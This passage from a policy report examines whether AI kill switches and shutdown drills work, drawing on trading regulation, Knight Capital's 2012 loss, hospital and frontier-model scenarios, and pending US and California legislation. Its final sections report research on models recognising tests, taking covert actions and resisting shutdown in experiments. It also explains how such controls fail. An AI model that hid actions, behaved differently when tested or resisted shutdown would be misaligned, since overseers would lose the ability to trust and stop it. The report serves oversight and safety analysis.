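| The recruiter's account lacks permission to pause | 30% | No, because an engineer runs the test |

The coverage is 30%, and repeating the same test every month would not raise it. The provider could raise it to 100% by connecting a dummy mail system and having a recruiter issue the command. The percentages would be guesswork at first, but an auditor could use even a rough list to see what a passed test had left out.

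### Kill functionality in trading

Trading firms are a closer comparison because they must stop software that can place thousands of orders before anyone reacts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which Article 12 defines as the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order.

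Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and the algorithm may keep sending new orders. Article 14 therefore requires the firm to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing any remaining orders and positions. The firm must have a policy on using the kill functionality and be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading. It must review and test these arrangements every year.

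Article 9 requires an annual self-assessment. The firm's risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, it must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This is a sensible test because overload is one of the more likely reasons to need a stop. But the firm must run the test without affecting live trading, so the test may not reveal a fault in the live connection to an exchange.

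Other rules require alerts to reach the staff who monitor trading within five seconds of the event. The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member switches it back on.

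The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. To examine how firms apply them, its financial regulator, the FCA, read the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025). Some self-assessments did not cover every element of the rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress. If a self-assessment omits a control, the firm may never have considered whether that control works.

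National authorities in the EU have supervised testing differently, and in February ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued guidance to make their approaches more consistent. According to *MiFID II*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, authorities should check how firms cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment, and firms should guard against small changes that together alter a model's output substantially without anyone testing the result. Small changes to the hiring tool could also add up untested if the provider tested the pause command only after major updates.

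The American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, but it does not mention a kill switch. Brokers must review the effectiveness of these controls at least once a year and document the review, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, still finds firms that fail to document the review. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists as good practice testing whether "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, trigger when they should.

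### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router, SMARS, went out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, begins its account with a hidden fault much like the stuck valve.

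SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had traded enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was filled, but nobody was using it, so the fault stayed hidden for seven years.

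In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the work. The programme started on 1 August:

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.
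- **After the market opened.** The eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without regard to how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.
- **As the positions grew.** Senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring tool did not display it. The tool also sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.
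- **During the attempted repair.** Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). They averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

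Knight could stop its router, SMARS, and eventually did. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff tried to find and fix the fault while the router kept trading. A drill with a simulated runaway router might have revealed these gaps, if nobody had told the staff beforehand to disconnect it.

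The annual review did not reveal it either. Knight's compliance department had judged the firm's controls adequate before the rule took effect in July 2011. According to the SEC, that assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only identify them. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was unintentional but still found the certificate defective.

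Knight had also learned that a drill can itself cause harm. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When trading resumed on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from other systems.

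In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). The SEC also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its response to incidents.

Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a far stronger reason to test their stops than the penalty did. A hospital has less incentive to test the stop on a hiring tool, because most of the harm from a faulty tool falls on the nurses it wrongly rejects.

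### What an AI drill would have to include

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an article from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, sets out what someone would need to know before ordering an emergency shutdown: where the incident is coming from, what would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. A drill can test whether an organisation can answer these questions under time pressure. It should also cover how work continues during the stop and how the system returns to use.

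The table describes an invented drill with the hospital's hiring tool. The organisers use fictional applicants and make the tool reject everyone with a foreign nursing diploma.

| Element | What happens in the drill | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A recruiter notices the pattern and recognises it as a reason to stop | 38 minutes |
| Authority | The duty manager is in a meeting, so the recruiter finds a deputy, who orders the stop | 17 minutes |
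| Action | The recruiter issues the pause command | 1 minute |
| Confirmation | The ranking stops after four seconds, but staff see the mail server sending letters for nine minutes | 9 minutes |
| Fallback | Recruiters get a plain list of applicants and resume work by hand | 25 minutes |
| Restart | The provider corrects the fault, the hospital tests the tool again, and a named manager approves its return | 2 days |

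The last wrong letter goes out 65 minutes after the fault appears. The four seconds in the provider's test report cover only the ranking software. Staff spend 55 of the 65 minutes noticing the problem and getting permission to act, so faster software would hardly help. The hospital would do better to give recruiters the authority to pause the tool themselves.

The hospital should agree in advance on a trigger that staff can observe. For example, it could tell recruiters to pause the tool after ten consecutive unexplained rejections of qualified applicants. Too low a threshold would cause needless interruptions. Perez notes that stopping even an escalator without good reason can injure riders. Some drills should therefore present a minor fault that staff ought to handle without a shutdown.

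Authority is harder to arrange when several companies run parts of a system. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the organisation able to carry out a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. If the hiring tool runs on a cloud company's servers and the pause command fails, the hospital may need that company's help. The drill should include a real call to the emergency contact, preferably at night or on a weekend.

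Staff should have to choose the action themselves during a drill. If the organisers tell them which button to press, the drill only tests whether the button works. The options can range from blocking a single internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre, and Knight Capital's engineers chose one that made matters worse.

Staff should confirm the stop by checking the mail server as well as the hiring tool's own screen. They should save the logs before anyone begins repairs.

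A fallback needs its own trial because staff may have forgotten how to work without the tool, or there may no longer be enough of them to do so. The hospital could require recruiters to process a day's applications by hand and record how many they complete.

The restart is easy to neglect once the danger has passed. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The hospital would need to remove the fictional applicants and the artificial fault before using the tool again, or it could repeat what happened to Knight on Monday morning. In a real incident, it would also have to decide what to do about applicants the tool had already rejected.

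The hospital could rehearse some steps separately, calling the duty manager unexpectedly one month and pausing the tool for a single vacancy the next, and hold a full drill once a year. Like partial stroke tests, the smaller exercises would reveal some faults early with little disruption. They would not test whether one step leads promptly to the next, so the hospital should not replace the full drill with them.

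Feldgoise and colleagues discuss several proposals for compulsory AI kill switches but describe no shutdown exercise by a developer, deployer or government. Some organisations may have held such exercises privately. Real withdrawals of AI models also provide some evidence, but they are hard to compare because they lack a planned scenario and agreed time limits. A published drill record would be more useful if it gave the scenario, how long each element took, what went wrong, and which participants knew about the drill in advance.

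## Whether a frontier developer can show it could halt every copy

A hospital that tests the pause command on its hiring tool has one installation to check, but a frontier developer's model may run on thousands of machines at once, some of which belong to other companies. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. To run the model, a machine loads the weights and starts an instance, which is a running copy of the model. A developer that claims it can shut its model down is therefore claiming that it can stop every instance and that nobody could start a new one from a leftover file.

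### The parts of the claim

The claim is easier to check in five parts:

1. The developer has a complete inventory of the weights and running instances.
2. It has a working way to halt the model in each place.
3. Someone with authority to order the halt is available at any hour, including at other companies that control the machines.
4. The developer has measured how long the whole halt takes.
5. Someone outside the company has confirmed that nothing is still running.

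A developer can't halt copies of its model that it doesn't know about. Servers that handle paying customers are easy to list because billing requires a record of them. It takes more work to track down copies at cloud companies that resell access, agents that the developer's own researchers have left running, copies that outside testers use, and intermediate versions that engineers save during training. A developer may also know where its model is running without knowing what its agents are doing elsewhere. Perez recounts that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped an attack in July 2026 without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

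An auditor who hasn't seen the developer's inventory could test it by compiling a second list from sources such as cloud bills and network traffic records. Suppose the developer lists 40 deployments, the auditor finds 30, and 27 are on both lists. The auditor has found 67.5% of the developer's list. If the auditor found the same share of all deployments, the total would be 30 / 0.675, or about 44. The two lists together contain 43, so about one deployment would be missing from both.

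Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, and both would probably miss a copy that someone had deliberately hidden. The auditor could also have an employee start an unlisted instance and time how long the company takes to find it, much as airport security software plants images of weapons in baggage scans.

A halt is also hard to confirm. A dashboard that shows zero active instances covers only the instances it tracks. An outside observer would want to send test requests to every known access point and read the cloud companies' own records of chip use. The observer should then keep watching for several hours, because cloud software often restarts a service that stops unexpectedly. The observer should also look for jobs that agents have started on other machines.

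### Who can act at each level

A developer cannot carry out every halt itself. Feldgoise and colleagues describe "intervention levels" that range from the hardware a model needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order there. A cloud company, for example, can disconnect a machine that the developer only rents.

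The appropriate level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's internet address, restricting access to the API (the interface other software uses to access the model), blocking the software that connects the model to its tools, or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped a contained environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination among the owners.

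A successful halt at one level is weak evidence that a halt would work at the others. If a developer suspends a customer's account in front of an inspector, that doesn't show whether the cloud company could find and disconnect the right chips outside working hours. The broader measures are also harder to rehearse because they do more collateral damage. Cutting off a whole data centre would stop the model and any unrelated services in the building.

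Besides a list of contacts for each location, the developer would need contracts that require cloud resellers to act within a set time. Otherwise the developer might reach the right person and then have to wait while that person consults a lawyer.

### Why 95% at each location is not enough

Suppose a developer runs its model in five locations and holds a drill. The times are invented.

| Location | Who has to act | Time to halt |
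|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Its operations team | 6 minutes |
| A cloud reseller | The reseller's on-call staff | 41 minutes |
| Internal research agents | The research team | 15 minutes |
| Outside testers | The testers' own staff | 52 minutes |
| A government customer's closed network | The customer's staff | 58 minutes |

The average is about 34 minutes, but the whole halt took 58, because it was not complete until the slowest location had stopped.

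All five met a one-hour limit in this drill, but they might not do so every time. Suppose each location has a 95% chance of halting within the hour, and a failure at one makes a failure at another no more or less likely. The chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

In nearly one emergency in four, the model would still be running somewhere after an hour. To have a 95% chance of halting every copy, the developer would need about a 99% chance of success at each location. With twenty locations and a 95% chance at each, the chance of halting every copy would be only 36%.

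In practice, failures are often related. If all five locations depend on the same login system, shutdown may fail at all of them when that system goes down. The chance of a complete halt could then be as high as 95%, because the failures would happen in the same few emergencies, but in those emergencies the model would keep running everywhere. If failures never coincided, the chance of a complete halt would be 75%.

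A second method of halting at each location would help. If the developer's command and the cloud company's power cut each work 95% of the time and fail independently, both fail at a given location only 0.25% of the time. The chance of halting all five locations then rises to almost 99%. An auditor should check that the two methods don't rely on the same engineer or password.

A tester would need 59 successful trials in a row to be 95% confident that a location halts on time in at least 95% of cases, and 299 to be equally confident that it does so in at least 99%. Yearly demonstrations would take at least 59 years to provide enough trials, so the developer would have to run frequent small tests at each location and hold a full drill occasionally.

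A developer could run a full drill without interrupting a popular service by holding it when it retires an old model, which it has to switch off anyway. The drill could have a time limit and outside observers. It would be easier than an emergency shutdown, since customers would have had time to move to another model, but it would still test the inventory and the contacts at other companies.

### Released and stolen weights

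A developer cannot show that it could halt copies of a model whose weights have left its control. If it publishes the weights, people can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot halt the model on those machines. It cannot halt a stolen copy either, and it may not know that the copy exists. Its inventory would then look complete, and it could halt every copy on the list while the stolen one kept running.

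Parties other than the developer could sometimes help. A cloud company could cut off a customer running a stolen model on its servers, if it recognised the model. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out that people can use and modify open models with little monitoring, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect.

A developer can therefore claim at most that it could halt every copy under its control on a given date. To claim more, it would need separate evidence, such as access records and security tests, that nobody had taken the weights. That evidence would not help if the developer had published the weights.

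### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The closest thing to a live test so far was a government order that Perez describes. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which was the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with additional filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

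On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. This figure is a deadline, whereas a measured halt time would run from the order to the last request either model answered.

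The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It trained a new filter to block the method, and access returned in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide release on 1 July.

The episode is good evidence that Anthropic could close customer access to a model at short notice, since the company was acting on a real order that it disagreed with. The government had asked it to restrict some users, but Anthropic lacked a narrower control and could comply only by cutting off all of them.

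The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic could halt every copy. A company can withdraw a model from customers without unloading it from its own servers, recalling copies from outside testers or ending internal experiments. Anthropic must also have kept the weights, because it later brought the model back. The withdrawal did not test whether the company could stop an agent that was already causing harm or a model that resisted. Perez considers such resistance possible for a sufficiently capable system.

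The staged return is itself useful evidence. A shutdown demonstration could include it by requiring the developer to show who may restart the model and what they must check first.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft dates from 13 July, before the Hugging Face attack became public, though many news reports linked the bill to the attack.

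According to Anadolu Agency's summary, the bill would generally apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company would also have to operate the system, offer it to outside users through an API or hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only published weights would therefore seem to fall outside the bill. A company that published weights and also ran such a service might be covered, but it still could not halt the downloaded copies.

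Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop a model from processing new requests;
- restrict or end users' access and block suspicious accounts;
- reduce the model's computing power;
- disable individual capabilities;
- shut the model down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, subverting its monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out, because the bill gives the government no direct access to developers' servers.

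The developer would have to act "as soon as practicable", save the weights and operational records, and confirm that it had taken the required measures. Officials could check through audits, operational data, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews. These checks would provide much better evidence than the developer's word. Inspectors could compare the confirmation with the cloud companies' records and look for instances missing from the developer's list.

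These checks come after an order, however, so officials who wait for an emergency to make them could discover a faulty shutdown procedure only when they need it. "As soon as practicable" also sets no deadline for an inspector to check. Saving the weights makes sense because investigators may need them, but someone could restart the saved copy, so inspectors should also find out who has access to it.

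The emergency provisions generally cover behaviour outside controlled tests, so an incident involving internal research agents might not trigger them, even though those agents may be among the hardest instances to track.

A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, less than either maximum fine. A company with AI revenue of $50 billion a year would earn about $137 million a day, and even the larger fine would take less than 15% of that. The largest developers might find it cheaper to pay the fines for a few days than to shut down a profitable model.

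In August Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). It was still not law on 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

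### California's proposal for tests before an emergency

California's panel recommended shutdown demonstrations in its November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, and these would provide evidence earlier. Developers would have to prepare "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

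The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would coordinate their protocols with cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test them periodically and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

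Cloud providers' involvement matters because they control some of the means of shutting a model down. Including them in a test could show that the machines stop, and not only that the developer's staff know which command to send. A pass on the copying check is harder to trust, because a model that doesn't copy itself during a test might still do so under other conditions.

UA.News reports that the state could order an immediate halt if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would be mainly responsible for containing the problem, and officials would step in if the developer could not or would not act. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but the order would take effect in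 the meantime.

After each order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. Over time, those investigations could produce comparable records of real halts, which hardly exist today. The panel would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks.

The report concedes that models already on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. Legislators could not propose bills based on the recommendations before 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority", Jefferson Public Radio reports.

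### Safety cases for training runs

A demonstration shows what happened on one day with one version of a model, but the model changes during training. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer that halted a model at the start of a run could use one to explain why it should still be able to do so two months later.

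The main claim in such a case might be that staff can stop the run and all its agents within ten minutes. The developer would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will notice a reason to stop | Trials with simulated warning signs | The model behaves well only while someone is monitoring it |
| The on-call engineer may stop the run alone | A written rule and unannounced calls at night | The engineer asks a manager first because a stop is expensive |
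| The command stops training and all agents | Timed trials on the same machines | An agent has started a job somewhere else |
| Nobody restarts the run too early | Access records for the saved versions | An automatic system resumes from the latest one |

The last column matters most to a reviewer. A developer has an incentive to write a persuasive argument, so the reviewer should look for evidence against each claim and repeat some of the trials. The developer should also state in the case when it expires, because the earlier trials may no longer apply if engineers give the model a new tool or connect the run to another data centre.

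Training creates many more copies to track. If engineers save a version every six hours for 60 days, they have 240 sets of weights. Saved files do nothing by themselves, but somebody could load any of them, so the inventory has to include each one until the developer deletes it.

The developer's case also needs to state clearly what would trigger a shutdown. RAND notes that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and that there is no clear threshold at which a loss of control should start an emergency response. Without one, a developer could take three days to decide whether to stop a run, even if it had proved it could do so in ten minutes.

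### Cost, misuse and false assurance

TechTarget warns that a kill switch may be difficult for developers to build, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity. A bank that relies on one model for customer service could lose that service within minutes if an incident elsewhere triggered a shutdown.

The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this, because it could require a developer to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would help only if it did not have the same fault. The revenue and computing thresholds would also exempt small developers. For the largest developers, the inventory and contact lists would probably cost little compared with training a model, though regular tests at other companies would cost more. TechTarget advises companies to consider shutdown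 capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires them, which would also give them a chance to prepare a fallback.

The power to order a shutdown could also be abused. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. A government might use a weak safety argument to punish a company it disliked, or to silence a service that people used to criticise it. This concern is reasonable given that the government never published the June order, stated its legal basis or disclosed a specific national security finding.

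Supporters can cite the same episode as a reason to legislate, since the government forced a withdrawal without a dedicated AI law. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and describes a complete shutdown as the last resort under his bill.

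A court could check a shutdown order against the bill's list of triggers and its requirement of proportionality. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court. But the request would not suspend the order, so a wrongful shutdown could do considerable damage before a judge ruled on it. The government could reduce the risk of abuse by publishing its reasons soon after each order, removing only the dangerous technical details.

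The most serious objection to the demonstrations themselves is that they could give false assurance. If officials watched a developer shut down a customer-facing service, the public might believe that the developer could stop the model everywhere. Bureau of AI makes the related point that emergency powers are of little use if nobody knows what evidence should trigger them or has tested the procedure.

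A regulator could limit this by requiring a short public statement with every result. The statement would include the model version, the types of location tested, how long each took to halt, and any that failed. It would also include whether the weights had ever been public and which locations the developer had left out, so a developer that had tested only its customer service would have to disclose that.

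## Why a passed test may not predict an emergency

The hospital with the nurse-ranking tool could rehearse a pause every month for a year, succeed every time, and still fail to pause the tool in an emergency. Twelve rehearsals are a small sample, and an emergency may disable things that worked during the rehearsals. The manager may hesitate when a pause costs money. Some AI systems may also respond differently to a test than to a real order to stop.

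### What a clean record proves

If the pause fails in a share *p* of attempts, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, a statistician rules out every failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The shortcut works well for long records but overstates the limit for short ones. For twelve drills, it gives 25% instead of the exact 22%.

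| Successful trials, no failures | Highest failure rate still possible | Time needed at one trial a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3 months |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 59 | 5% | about 5 years |
| 299 | just under 1% | about 25 years |

The 22% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the hospital's pause may never fail. If the hospital had considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the drills, then after twelve clean drills it would expect the pause to fail one time in fourteen, on average. But twelve clean drills alone are too few to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

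One failure in twelve drills raises the limit to 34%, and a claim of less than 1% would then need 473 trials instead of 299. The hospital therefore has a reason to blame a failed drill on the test set-up and run it again, so an auditor should ask for records of abandoned drills as well as completed ones.

Updates also make earlier drills weaker evidence. If the provider changed the tool after the ninth drill, only three drills tested the current version. The earlier nine are still some evidence if the update did not change the pause function, but somebody has to confirm that it didn't.

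The provider could issue the pause command 299 times overnight on a test server, but that would support a claim about the software alone.

### Failures that come together

The formula also assumes that the drills resemble the emergency. Drills usually take place when the network is up, the right people are at work and nothing else has gone wrong. In an emergency, one event can disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

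Suppose the hospital can pause the tool with a button or by phoning the provider, and each method fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both methods fail together 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 emergencies. Now suppose that a tenth of each method's failures come from a network outage that takes down the button and the hospital's internet phones together. The chance that both fail is then

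0.5% + (4.5% × 4.5%) ≈ 0.7%

Both methods fail in about one in 142 emergencies (0.7%), mostly because of the outage. Halving the other faults in both methods would only reduce this to about 0.55%, but a phone line that doesn't use the hospital's network would reduce it to about 0.2%.

The outage may also be more likely in an emergency than on an ordinary day. If an attacker corrupts the hiring tool, the same attack may take down the login system that recruiters need to pause it. Suppose the login system is down for one ordinary hour in a thousand but during one emergency in four. Only about one in a thousand drills at ordinary times would fail, so the record would look excellent even though a quarter of attempts to pause the tool in an emergency would fail. Attackers can also target safety controllers directly, as the makers of the Triton malware did.

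A staff shortage can also be a common cause. Suppose a faulty update affects all 200 hospitals that use the tool. Each hospital may have reached the provider's hotline within two minutes during its own drill. But if two staff answer the calls and each call takes ten minutes, the last hospital will wait more than sixteen hours.

### Why people hesitate to stop

Someone who orders a pause accepts a definite cost now to avoid a possible harm later. Suppose pausing the hiring tool costs the hospital €20,000 in lost work. If the tool is faulty, leaving it on will cause €200,000 of harm, most of it to rejected nurses and only €25,000 of it to the hospital. A manager who counts everyone's losses should pause the tool once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, but one who counts only the hospital's losses would wait until it exceeds 80%.

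A drill barely tests this choice, because a simulated pause has few real consequences and the participants know the organisers expect one. A simulator check can show that pilots know how to break off an unstable landing, but the aviation research Perez cites found that they rarely do so on real flights. At Knight Capital, too, staff tried to repair the order router while it kept losing money.

People also hesitate when they are unsure who has the authority to order a shutdown. Financial Express reports that Perez found no usable stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents he kept for analysis. In about four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. Incident records are biased, but these figures still suggest that a drill should check who may give the order as carefully as it checks whether the command works.

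An organisation can reduce hesitation by agreeing on a trigger in advance and by promising not to punish anyone for a pause made in good faith. An inspector can look for hesitation in the record of unnecessary pauses. If managers paused the tool whenever the chance of a fault reached 10%, many pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, so a hospital that has had several serious warnings but no unnecessary pauses may be waiting too long.

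### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a valve under inspection, an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Recognizing a test in this way is called evaluation awareness.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained two OpenAI models to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from their users. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Comments in the models' written reasoning that they might be in a test became more common over the same training, rising from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate OpenAI training run without any safety training, the rate of such comments rose from 2% to 20.6%.

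The researchers then removed comments about being tested from the models' reasoning or inserted them, and the rate of covert actions changed. Awareness of the test therefore affected behaviour, and both OpenAI and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warn that it may have distorted the results. The increase in such comments is too small to explain the whole improvement, unless the models often recognised a test without mentioning it.

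A model may well detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six openly available models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that a model uses the information, but it means that reading the model's reasoning may not reveal everything it has detected.

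Other studies have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model scored 0.714 on the same scale, below the 0.819 people scored in earlier research. Ability increased only weakly with model size, and training models to follow instructions made more difference. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) also disputes that awareness rises steadily with size. These models are much smaller than frontier developers' best models, so their scores may understate what the newest systems can detect.

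*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models tend to recognise a test by its format, such as multiple-choice answers, while larger ones often do so by reasoning about the situation. Changing the format may therefore not be enough to disguise a test from a larger model.

If a model stops whenever it recognises a shutdown test, it will pass a thousand tests it recognises, and the results will provide no information about whether it would obey an order it believes is real. This is a worse problem than a small sample, because running more tests of the same kind does not fix it.

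### Whether models comply with an order to stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) critically reviews the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to keep answering in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

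Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind responded that the models might have been confused, because the original instructions asked them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the DeepMind researchers explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the model it was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they add that Google's Gemini often considered whether the set-up was a trick or whether the real puzzle was to get past the shutdown notice. If so, recognising a test could make a model look more resistant than it would be in real use.

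Thorstad also objects that the experiment covered a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that after the clearer instructions the problem lay mostly with one model. These are good reasons not to treat 88 to 95% as a forecast. But ambiguity is itself a risk, as the DeepMind researchers accept, because a developer can't foresee every situation in which a model will have to interpret its instructions. For example, a tired engineer may phrase an emergency order badly.

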